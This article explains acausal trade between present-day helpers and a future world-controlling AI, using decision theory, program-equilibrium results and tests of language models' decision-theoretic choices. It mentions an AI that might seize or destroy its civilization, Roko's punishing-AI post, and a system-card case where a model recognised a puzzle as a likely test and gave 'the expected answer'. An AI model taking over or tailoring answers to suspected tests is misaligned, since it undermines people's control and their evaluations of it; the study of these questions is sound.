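# Acausal trade with a future all-powerful AI: the logic, its assumptions and its critics

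## The proposed exchange and the ideas it rests on

Acausal trade with a future AI is a proposed bargain between people alive today and a superintelligent AI that nobody has built yet. A person, the helper, gives time or money now to something that serves the AI's goals, most obviously building the AI. The helper expects the AI to reward those who helped once it can. The two sides never meet or exchange a message, and no court could hold the AI to the deal. People who take the idea seriously think the bargain can hold anyway, because each side can work out what the other will do and choose accordingly.

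The AI in question is a singleton. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, one that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world republic or a dictatorship could qualify, but here the word means a single superintelligent AI that controls the world. Such an AI could give almost any reward, but nothing could force it to. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind, which could be good, bad or neutral. Altair, Davis and colleagues point out in *Singleton* that one might even destroy the civilization it came from, so a helper cannot assume the AI's goodwill.

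In acausal trade, each side does what the other wants, without communication or enforcement, because it predicts that the other will do the same. *Acausal trade* (Fox, 2012), an article on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, is the standard account. Discussions often start with agents in symmetrical positions. For example, a blog series also titled *Acausal trade* puts them in separate rooms, where they will never interact and cannot be sure of one another.

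The bargain with a future AI is lopsided. The LessWrong article covers this case in one sentence, which says that one agent may be in the other's future. The helper acts first and cannot observe the future, while the AI can study the past through surviving bank records, letters, published arguments and other evidence. Causation also runs in only one direction. The helper's gift may benefit the AI by helping to bring it about, but the reward comes later and cannot cause the gift. Only the helper's expectation of a reward can do that, and the helper forms this expectation before there is any AI to observe.

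A page on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes a simplified version of the exchange with two agents, Alice and Bob. Bob will exist only after Alice has acted. Bob's program produces things Alice likes if she left Bob a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice knows the program exactly, so she has a reason to leave the money before Bob exists. The bargain discussed here keeps the reward but not the punishment. It also drops the assumption that Alice knows the program exactly, which is a much larger change.

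### Three puzzles about prediction

Decision theorists, who study how to choose rationally, have argued for more than fifty years over whether it can be rational to pay for something you already have, or to give something up because somebody predicted that you would. They have argued largely through three puzzles.

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected the agent to take both.

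| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes (the lower row) pays $1,000 more in either column. Yet people who take one box usually leave much richer than people who take both. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. If the agent's choice counts as evidence about the prediction, one box is worth $990,000 on average and two boxes $11,000. With these prizes, one box is worth more on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

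The second puzzle is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, the players are psychological twins who know they reason the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares give each twin $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. These are the same four figures as in the table, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. The philosopher David Lewis had argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

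Parfit's hitchhiker, the third, is named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers a ride into town if the traveller will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce this after they arrive, but can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Being left to die would cost the traveller the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once safely in town, should the traveller pay? A 2013 blog post named after his book *Reasons and Persons* retells Parfit's own version. In it, a motorist whose car breaks down at midnight promises a stranger a great reward for a ride home, but cannot lie convincingly.

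Of the three, this one is closest to the bargain with an AI. The helper, like the driver, has to give first. The AI, like the traveller, decides whether to give anything in return once it no longer needs help. The driver can look at the traveller's face to judge whether he will keep his word, but the helper can't do this with the AI.

### What four theories advise

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the best causal effects, treating the past as fixed. An agent who follows it takes both boxes, defects against the twin and, once in town, refuses to pay. In Newcomb's problem, if q is the chance that the opaque box is full, one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and two boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. The driver can tell that such an agent would refuse to pay, and drives off. Defenders of CDT reply, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal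 Decision Theory*, that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality: it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box and still irrational to take one box. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, defended the same kind of distinction with a man who takes a drug that makes him briefly crazy, so that an armed robber's threats no longer work on him. The man is rational to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational.

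Evidential decision theory (EDT) says to choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Its followers take one box, since that is good news about what the box contains, and cooperate, since that is good news about the twin. But they do not pay the driver. For a traveller who can already see the town, paying brings no good news and loses $1,000, so the EDT agent also dies in the desert. A well-known objection to EDT supposes that a lesion gives people both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. The EDT agent abstains because smoking would be bad news about the lesion, even though abstaining protects nobody. Refined versions of EDT can avoid this result, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that those versions also take both boxes.

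In logical decision theories (LDT), a family that includes timeless and functional decision theory, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare agent and predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7,336, the other will too unless there is a fault. In the same way, an accurate prediction matches the choice it predicts. Dependence in this sense is how much one side's choice would have differed if the other side's had been different, and it needs no causal link between them. An LDT agent therefore takes one box, cooperates with the twin and pays the driver. In Yudkowsky's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the agent reasons that if its procedure for behaving in town had produced a refusal to pay, it would have died in the desert.

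An agent using functional decision theory must ask what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output, which is a little like asking what would follow if 6,288 and 1,048 did not add up to 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this their theory's main drawback compared with CDT. Philosophers have been slow to take up the theory. Schwarz writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. He judges the theory to be wrong and unlikely to win over academics.

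Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the rule that one should follow the policy that looked best before one learned which situation one is in. The cryptographer Wei Dai set out the idea in August 2009 in the LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and many writers count it as a member of the LDT family. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states it exactly. The agent considers every possible policy f, meaning a complete list of what to do on each possible input, and computes

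EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes E, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is how good E is. The agent finds the policy with the highest total and then does whatever that policy prescribes for the input it actually receives. For the hitchhiker, suppose that the driver misjudges payers and refusers equally often, one time in a hundred. The policy of paying in town then has an expected cost of $10,990 (a 99 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,000,000), and the policy of refusing has an expected cost of $990,000. So the agent pays, and seeing the town does not reopen the question. It also takes one box and cooperates with a twin who follows UDT. An AI that already exists is much like a traveller who is already in town, and this is why UDT matters so much to those who expect the AI to pay.

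### From superrationality to acausal trade

The idea that distant reasoners can cooperate without contact is older than these theories. In a June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), Douglas Hofstadter reported a game whose players received the rules by letter and answered by telephone. Twenty friends each chose once, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect against the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators would earn $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector facing a cooperator would earn $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each player would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

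Hofstadter argued that all twenty friends should cooperate. Two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. Likewise, if reason alone settles the choice, it settles it the same way for all twenty, so either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and cooperating pays better. Hofstadter called people superrational if they reason like this and count on the others to do so as well. In the event, fourteen friends defected and earned $43 each, while six cooperated and earned $15 each. Some of the six cooperated for reasons other than this argument, including one who did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector. It was a small game among acquaintances, but the result counts against assuming that clever people facing the same problem will reason alike.

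Others reached the idea through philosophy. John Leslie (1991) imagined a double in another half of the universe who is bound to throw a stone whenever Leslie does, and wrote of "quasi-causing" the double's throw. The computer scientist Gary Drescher, in the book *Good and Real* (2006), proposed a "subjunctive means-end relation", which links an act to a desired state of affairs that the act does not cause. Drescher applied it to Newcomb's problem and then to the prisoner's dilemma, and used it as a basis for the golden rule. Clark, in a review also titled *Good and Real*, admitted that the argument was not yet intuitive after a first reading.

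Hofstadter's players are alike, and Drescher's are more or less alike, but Fox's article dropped that requirement. The traders may differ in nature and in goals, and neither has to know that the other exists, only to give it some probability. In the article's toy example, one agent values time and another values space, and either may find itself in a world rich in what the other wants. Each can then do the other a large favour while giving up little itself. Dropping the requirement of similarity allows for a bargain between a person and an AI, but it also removes the similar players' reason for confidence, which was that each could learn what the other would do by looking inward. When LessWrong republished the article as *Gems from the Wiki*, one reader called it insufficiently explained and wrong in various details.

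### What the bargain needs

A person today has reason to help a future singleton for the sake of a reward only if all of the following hold.

- The AI repays. It has to be the kind of agent that pays for help it already has, as the traveller does who hands over the $1,000.
- Each side can predict the other, well enough that what one does depends on what the other does. Theorists have studied the ideal case in program games, where each player is a program that can read the other's code.
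- The helper can identify the partner. Many possible AIs might become the singleton, and help for one may be useless or harmful to another.
- The price suits both. The help must be worth more to the AI than the reward costs it, and the prospect of the reward must be worth more to the helper than the help. Fox's article adds that the weaker side must be able to do something the stronger side finds worthwhile, which is not obvious when one side controls the world.
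- The deal is an offer and not a threat. Bob's program could punish Alice as easily as reward her, and it was a punishing AI that a LessWrong user called Roko described in a notorious post of July 2010.

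## Why a future AI might repay help it has already received

By the time a future AI can reward its helpers, it already has their help. They can't take it back, and a singleton has no court or rival to fear, so the obvious choice is to give nothing in return. People who still expect a reward base their argument on the thought experiment called Parfit's hitchhiker, with the AI as the traveller and the helper as the driver.

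In the hitchhiker analogy, the AI is the traveller and the helper is the driver. The help corresponds to the ride, the reward to the $1,000, and reaching town to the moment when the AI exists, controls the world and could reward the helper. In both cases the reward is due only after the help has been received, when giving it brings no further benefit. The traveller can talk to the driver, but the AI can promise nothing because it does not exist when the helper decides, so the helper has to work out what kind of agent it will be. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) likens modelling another agent's way of deciding to judging someone by reputation. An unbuilt AI has no reputation, so the helper has only general arguments about how it would reason.

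### At the moment of payment

Suppose the AI has studied the past and knows that a particular person helped it. It could reward that person, but doing so would slightly set back its own goals.

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) considers only the effects of its actions. A reward would use up resources and could not cause the help, which came years earlier, so the agent refuses to give it. It might still repay the help for an ordinary reason, such as keeping a good reputation among people whose help it will need again, but a singleton (here, an AI that controls the world) may not need anyone's help.

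An EDT agent also refuses to repay. Its willingness to repay would be evidence that people had helped if it didn't already know, but this AI has read the records. If it had to choose a policy before reading them, it might choose to repay, so an EDT agent can have a reason not to look. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that functional decision theory (FDT) has the advantage that agents who follow it never assign information a negative value.

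An LDT agent considers what would have happened if its decision procedure had produced a refusal to repay. A helper with an accurate enough model of that procedure would have foreseen the refusal and kept the money, so the agent repays. The two don't need to think alike. In Newcomb's problem, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, the agent in effect has a "twin" inside the predictor's mind, although the predictor may reason quite differently. An LDT agent doesn't repay out of gratitude, so if the person would have helped whatever the AI was going to do, it keeps the reward, just as it would take both boxes from someone who had filled them without predicting anything.

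A UDT agent compares whole policies, such as "reward those who helped" and "reward nobody", across all the ways history might have gone, including those in which too few people helped and the AI never existed. If rewarding helpers does better overall, the agent repays them. UDT and FDT agree here because they are closely related. Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe FDT as a generalization of UDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a defence of FDT published in a peer-reviewed philosophy journal.

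### When repaying is the better policy

Whether LDT and UDT agents repay help therefore depends on how much the prospect of a reward changes what people do. To make this exact, let b be the AI's expected gain from one person's help, measured by the AI's own goals, and let r be the expected cost of repaying that person. Let q1 be the chance that a person helps if the AI is the kind that repays, and q0 the chance that they help if it is not.

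An AI that repays gets the help with probability q1 and pays for it each time, so its policy is worth q1(b − r). An AI that refuses gets the help with probability q0 and pays nothing, so its policy is worth q0 × b. Repaying is therefore better when

q1(b − r) > q0 × b.

Collecting the terms in b gives (q1 − q0) × b > q1 × r, and dividing both sides by q1 × b gives

(q1 − q0)/q1 > r/b.

The left-hand side is the fraction of a repaying AI's helpers who would not have helped an AI that refuses to repay. The right-hand side is the value the AI gives up by rewarding them, divided by the value of their help.

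Take b = 100 and r = 1, so that the reward costs one per cent of what the help is worth.

| q1 | q0 | Value of repaying | Value of refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 29.7 | 29.0 | Repay |
| 0.30 | 0.297 | 29.7 | 29.7 | Neither |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 29.7 | 30.0 | Refuse |

In the top row, 100 people might help. An AI that repays help gets 30 helpers, and one that refuses gets 29. The 30 rewards use up 30 units of value and the extra helper adds 100, so the repaying AI gains 70 overall, even though 29 of the rewards go to people who would have helped anyway. It would break even if each reward used 3.33 units. In the bottom row, repaying brings no extra helper, so the AI gains nothing from its 30 rewards.

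Only the ratio between the two chances matters, so the result would be the same if helpers were ten times rarer, with q1 at 0.03 and q0 at 0.029. Parfit's hitchhiker easily meets the condition. In that case, b is $1,000,000, r is $1,000, and the driver picks up 99 per cent of those who would pay and 1 per cent of those who would refuse. The left-hand side is then about 0.99 and the right-hand side is 0.001.

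The argument therefore doesn't need good prediction, as long as the reward takes few of the AI's resources and people respond at least slightly to what the AI will really do. Someone who believes that every possible AI will repay is right whenever the AI does repay, but isn't responding to it in this sense. They would help an AI that won't repay just as readily, which makes q1 and q0 equal. Soares, who helped devise FDT, argues that people today can only guess what the AI will do. If he is right, the bottom row is the realistic one.

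The AI also has to estimate q0, the chance of getting help if it were a kind of agent that it is not. Yudkowsky and Soares would have it suppose that a fixed mathematical function had given a different output. Schwarz objects that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If so, the AI could as easily conclude that people would have helped more as that they would have helped less. He asks why the agent should not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice. Agents of that kind could exist, so this supposition involves no contradiction. It is enough to make sense of q1 and q0, so the repayment condition does not require an account of impossible mathematics. The condition still requires the AI to judge its policy in a way that many philosophers reject.

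### Whether past help should still count

An AI that has read the records knows it received the help, so the chance that it was helped is 1 whether it now repays or refuses. The calculation assumes that the help is still uncertain. With q1 and q0 both at 1, the left-hand side of the condition is zero, and the condition fails for any r above zero. The AI gets b − r if it repays and b if it refuses. The gain b favours repayment only if the AI judges its policy from a standpoint before it knew that it existed, when the help was still uncertain.

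Schwarz considers this kind of reasoning a mistake. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people demands a single payment of $1. An FDT agent refuses, because agents who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, because you are already being blackmailed and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Likewise, going without help is no longer possible for an AI that people have already helped. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

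Another of his cases, Procreation, is closer to the AI's situation because the past benefit is existence itself. A man knows that having a child would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man might well never have been born, and he values existing, even miserably. Under FDT, he should therefore have the child, although this means accepting a miserable life to secure an existence he already has. An AI that rewards its makers because it might otherwise never have existed reasons in the same way. The reward may be a far smaller sacrifice than a lifetime of misery, which makes the conclusion easier to accept but does not correct the reasoning if it is faulty.

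Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the more general charge that such problems reward irrationality. They concede that one can rig a problem in favour of a bad theory, for example with a predictor that gives prizes only to people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to which decision people will make, however they reach it, so the problem is not unfair to theories that do badly on it. The same holds for helpers, who care whether the AI will repay, not which theory of choice it uses.

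Schwarz does allow one way FDT agents may do better. An engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime should consider how others will respond to the agent's dispositions, since those responses are consequences of the design. This reasoning covers the traveller in the desert, whose disposition to pay already exists when the driver looks for it. It does not obviously cover an AI whose dispositions form only after it has been helped, because the help cannot then be a consequence of them. Including the AI requires accepting that the help can depend on its dispositions without being caused by them, which is what the two sides disagree about.

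### The case for updatelessness, and doubts about it

Supporters of UDT often defend it with counterfactual mugging, a harder case than the hitchhiker. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it expects you would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, so paying can now only lose you $100, although a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average before the toss. *Another attempt to explain UDT* argues that you should pay because your decision affects what happens in both the heads world and the tails world, and the two have equal weight. The agent does not update on seeing tails when it chooses a policy, so it still pays.

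The AI in the worked example is partly in this position. Of every 30 helpers it rewards, 29 would also have helped an AI that refused to repay them. For any one helper, the benefit of a policy of repaying lies mainly in other ways that things could have gone. An AI that repays has to give weight to those possibilities even though it knows they did not happen.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a critic of updateless decision theory (UDT), sees no reason to act as though he cared about worlds that do not exist. He argued the point with Wei Dai, who devised the theory, in the comments on Matolcsi (2024), *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. DiGiovanni cares, for its own sake, only about the real world. He thinks people usually justify acting as though they cared about other worlds by saying that a rational agent should stay consistent over time, and he finds no independent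 support for that requirement. He also doesn't accept the hypothesis that every mathematically possible world is real. If it were true, anyone who cares about what exists would have a reason to care about those other worlds too.

Dai answered that it was still puzzling why you would ever want to restrict your later self's choices. If only one world is real and you care only about that one, your later self knows more about it than you do now. DiGiovanni replied with the example of the hitchhiker. In the desert, the traveller is better off if the driver expects payment, and so has a reason to commit to paying. Once at the cash machine, the traveller is better off not paying. DiGiovanni saw nothing odd in this, because the traveller's incentives changed with the situation.

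This disagreement matters a great deal for the bargain, and greater intelligence might not settle it. Dai and DiGiovanni are arguing about whether to care about what did not happen, and a superintelligent AI could not learn the answer from any record, even though it would know far more than they do about what happened in its past. Two equally capable AIs could read the same letters and bank statements and still differ on whether to repay the help.

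In the same exchange, Dai wrote that he no longer fully endorses UDT, although he still thinks it is better than any other specific approach he knows. In his list of open problems, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he leaves open whether the theory is even on the right track. One of the problems is that UDT has no place for indexical values, which are preferences that refer to "me" or "here". Humans seem to have such values, and an AI that wanted good results for itself in the history it actually inhabits would have them too.

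A second problem is free riding. Suppose a population consists mostly of UDT agents, with a few CDT agents, and pairs of them play a single prisoner's dilemma without knowing each other's type. The CDT agents do better because they benefit from others' cooperation without cooperating themselves. Similarly, an AI could accept help without repaying it if people expected superintelligent AIs in general to repay help and could not identify those that wouldn't.

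Dai objects even more strongly to building UDT into an AI. If UDT works as intended, an AI that uses it would endorse it on reflection, and so would keep using it forever, even if someone found a better theory. Builders who share this worry would avoid making the kind of AI most likely to repay past help.

### An AI that rewrites its own rules

The AI's starting point may seem to hardly matter, since an intelligent CDT agent can see that agents who keep bargains often do better, and could rewrite itself to become one. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a CDT agent who can bind herself to take only one box before the predictor in Newcomb's problem has made its prediction. She would gladly do so, because binding herself causes the predictor to fill the box. In Yudkowsky's telling of the hitchhiker, the traveller wishes he could answer "yes" truthfully. He would rewrite his own mind in the desert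 if he could.

The same reasoning does not apply to help given before the agent could rewrite itself. Suppose a CDT agent starts running on 1 January 2040 and can rewrite itself that day. Someone who considers helping it in 2041 can inspect the new version or learn how it behaves, so the agent has reason to adopt a disposition to repay, which can bring in help it would not otherwise get. Someone who helped in 2030 decided ten years before the rewrite, so a disposition to repay that person would make the agent give up r without causing any help. The agent therefore rewrites itself to honour bargains only when the other side's prediction comes after 1 January 2040.

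The new version would take one box if the predictor examined it in 2041, but both boxes if the predictor had finished in 2039. It would also have no reason to start cooperating with earlier predictors, because doing so would still mean giving something up without causing any benefit. Anyone who helps before the AI exists therefore helps too early to be repaid. The traveller can change his mind while he is still in the desert, but by the time the AI exists, this help has already been given. The AI could have reason to repay only help given after it came into existence and before it stopped needing anyone.

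A CDT agent also wouldn't repay merely because it had read about UDT and understood it, just as an atheist can study theology without converting. So it matters which decision theory the AI follows when it first becomes able to choose for itself. Matolcsi thinks there is a decent chance that the first AI to take over will follow something like CDT, and finds it strange that other LessWrong writers are so sure it will follow UDT.

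A CDT agent could still repay past help for reasons other than bargaining. Schwarz points out that changing what CDT agents want can make them cooperate. If each twin in the prisoner's dilemma cares as much about the other's prison sentence as about her own, both will cooperate under CDT. Similarly, an AI would reward past helpers if it valued gratitude or if its builders had designed it to reward them. It would not need to treat the past as depending on its choice.

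### How language models answer such questions

Since 2024, several people have tested which of these theories language models favour, some of them informally. The 2025 post *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported that every model tried on Newcomb's problem took one box. None named FDT, though some gave reasons that resembled it. Others openly preferred EDT. The post warned that the models' stated reasons may not be their real ones, and that different wording might change the result.

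*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* repeated the test on models from early 2026, with different prizes, and added the smoking lesion problem and a puzzle about probability. The models took one box and chose to smoke. This combination is more telling than one-boxing alone because only a theory like FDT recommends both choices, while standard EDT advises against smoking and CDT against taking one box. However, people have published arguments about these puzzles for decades, so the models may be repeating what they learned from that text.

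A more systematic test is DTBench, a set of 537 hand-written multiple-choice questions from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. According to Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress, 407 of the questions have correct answers. They test whether a model can work out, for instance, what a theory recommends when an agent faces copies of itself. Random guessing would score 40 per cent. The other 130 questions are about attitudes, such as whether the model would take one box, and have no correct answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, answered 98 per cent of the 407 correctly. Leading models clearly understand the theories, but that doesn't mean they would act on them.

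The most detailed results on models' attitudes to decision theories come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic tested its recent models on an earlier version of these questions, from a 2024 study by Oesterheld and colleagues, and reproduced the study's finding that models with a better understanding of decision theory favoured EDT over CDT more often. A given model also favoured EDT more when it used more computation to answer. Anthropic then looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 had explicitly worked out what FDT or a close relative would recommend. In 90, it concluded that FDT and EDT gave the same answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT matched CDT rather than EDT, and it chose FDT's answer in 10. Anthropic suggests that the trend may really be towards FDT, which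 matches EDT on most of the questions.

One of the 12 transcripts shows how much these tests can resemble an exam. The puzzle concerned a perfect predictor's letter demanding $100 million. Mythos 5 recognized the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled which answer they defend, called it "the expected answer" and gave it. Anthropic adds that the model may have suspected it was being tested. Some attitude questions are also hard to interpret. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* discusses one about whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer when it notices that a program will train another AI to behave more in line with CDT than with EDT. Another Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, answered "No" all four times. That counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could easily give it too.

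In another experiment, reported in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed more than 200,000 decisions that seven leading models made in games. The models cooperated with a stranger as much as with a copy of themselves if they believed the stranger's choices were equally correlated with their own. This is encouraging for a bargain between a person and an AI because it suggests that the two parties need not be alike. But the game gave the models reason to believe in the correlation, and a future AI would also need a reason to believe that its choice was linked to that of someone long dead.

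Training could also push models the other way. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning, which strengthens the actions that earn a system high rewards, favours CDT. In a prisoner's dilemma between copies of a model, for example, a copy that defects against a cooperator scores higher than the cooperator, so training that compares individual scores strengthens defection. A singleton may have gone through far more training of this kind than any model tested so far. It would also have to give up real resources to repay help, whereas a model loses nothing by choosing the generous option in a questionnaire.

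The tests provide the least evidence about the decision that matters most here, which is whether to reward help already received. Once the AI knows it has received the help, CDT and EDT both recommend withholding the reward, and only LDT and UDT recommend giving it. In all 102 transcripts that Anthropic examined, Mythos 5 concluded that FDT agreed with either EDT or CDT. None of the transcripts covered the AI's situation, in which FDT recommends giving the reward and both older theories recommend withholding it.

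## How two agents can bargain by predicting each other

An AI gains from repaying help only if people's willingness to help depends on what it will actually do. Game theorists have proved that this kind of dependence can sustain a bargain in one setting, the program game. Each player writes a computer program to play for them, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing an action. The players play only once and don't negotiate.

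Take a prisoner's dilemma in which each player either gives the other 3 points (cooperates) or keeps 1 point (defects). Two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. A lone defector earns 4, and the cooperator gets nothing. If the players choose their actions directly, defecting is worth 1 point more whatever the other does. Economists and philosophers found a way out in the 1980s, and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, developed it into a general theory. Both players submit this program:

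```
if the other program is identical to this one: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

Both players then earn 3. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1, so neither can gain by switching alone. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

Only the program's author weighs consequences, and does so before play begins. Even an author who follows causal decision theory has reason to submit the program, because its text causes the other program to cooperate. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out that this avoids the question of how the agent itself should reason. The results in this field therefore show which bargains suitably written agents can keep, but not that a rational agent that has already been helped would choose to keep one.

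### Which deals can hold

Tennenholtz's main result covers any game with finitely many players and actions. Let u_i be player i's payoff, and let s_i be player i's strategy, which may be random. The lowest payoff to which the others can hold player i is

v_i = min over s_−i of max over s_i of u_i(s_i, s_−i),

where s_−i stands for the strategies of everyone else. The others choose the strategies that hurt player i most, and player i makes the best of it. The theorem states that a list of payoffs (u_1, …, u_n) can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when some combination of strategies produces it and u_i ≥ v_i for every player. Economists call results of this form folk theorems, and had long known similar ones for games that the same players repeat indefinitely.

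The proof extends the copy-checking program. Every player submits the same program, which lists each player's part in the deal and how to punish any player who deviates. If all the programs match, each plays its part. If player j's program differs, the others play strategies that hold j to v_j, so j gains nothing by deviating.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, v_i is 1, which leaves room for very unequal deals. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, a computer scientist who studies these games, gave an example in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time. With these payoffs, the first earns 1.8 on average and the second 3.4, and the deal holds because the first would earn only 1 by leaving it. It would hold even if the second player cooperated just a third of the time. Oesterheld has mixed feelings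 about folk theorems because they allow many bad outcomes as well as good ones. A helper who knew that some deal with a future AI was possible would still not know its terms.

Two programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves will defect against each other if one has an extra space in its code. A person and an AI will never be exact copies, so a bargain between them needs programs that respond to what the other does, however its code is written.

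### Simulating the other player

An obvious way to find out what a program will do is to run it. Suppose two programs each simulate the other playing against them, then copy the action it chooses. The first program simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on, so neither ever chooses an action.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple way out of the loop. The program first draws a random number, and with a small probability ε it cooperates without looking at its opponent:

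```
with probability ε: cooperate
otherwise: run the other program against this one and copy its action
```

When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain ends with probability 1. With ε at 1 per cent, the chain contains 99 simulations on average, and the chance of its passing 500 is below 1 per cent. The program at the end of the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies the one it simulated, so both real players cooperate.

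Cheating doesn't pay. If an opponent cooperates with probability p, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. The opponent keeps 1 point whenever it defects and receives 3 whenever the program cooperates, so on average it earns

(1 − p) + 3[ε + (1 − ε)p] = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

This rises with p as long as ε is below two thirds, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. At ε = 0.01, a program that always defects earns 1.03 instead of 3. Oesterheld compares the method to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, though here the earlier rounds happen only in simulation.

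With three players, the method fails because the simulations will probably never end. A program that simulates both opponents 99 per cent of the time starts 1.98 simulations on average, and each of those starts another 1.98, so the tenth level has more than 900 on average. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) calculate that the chance of such a process ever ending is ε/(1 − ε), where ε is the chance that a program runs no simulations. Here ε is 1 per cent, so the chance of the process ending is also about 1 per cent.

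Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the entries before the first one below ε. If there are none, it acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on the same list with one or more entries removed from the front. Each simulated program is therefore closer to the stopping entry than the program that started it, so the simulations eventually end. These programs can also look back over several simulated rounds. With a shared list, Cooper and colleagues recover essentially the whole folk theorem for any number of players. They require each player to do strictly better than v_i, and they also allow deals in which the players coordinate their random choices.

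Some deals are impossible if each program has only its own random numbers. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. A lone defector takes 14 and leaves the others with nothing. Two pirates who both hire lawyers can force a split of 9 each, but one lawyer can't stop a defector. The other two pirates have to punish a defector together, and when they simulate separately, one may see a defection that the other misses. Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs in a broad simulation-based class can sustain full cooperation in this game.

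The folk theorem still holds without shared randomness in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action. Gifts to a future AI would qualify if each gift's effect on the AI's prospects didn't depend on the other gifts, but not if the AI needed some minimum amount of help to exist.

### A game that resembles the bargain

A two-player trust game from the same paper is lopsided, like the bargain with an AI. The first player, who represents the helper, has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second player, who represents the AI. If sent, the money doubles to $6, and the second player then either returns $4 and keeps $2, or keeps everything.

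Cooper and colleagues give an equilibrium in which the first player sends the $3 and the second returns the $4. The second player's program always returns the money. The first player's program runs that program twice, with fresh random numbers each time, and sends the $3 only if it returns the $4 both times.

Running the second player's program twice removes the gain from being greedy at random. Suppose the program is greedy with probability q. If the first player ran it once, the money would arrive with probability 1 − q, and the second player would earn (1 − q)(2 + 4q) on average. At q = 0.25 that is $2.25, more than the $2 from honesty. With two runs the average is (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never more than $2 and is about $1.69 at q = 0.25.

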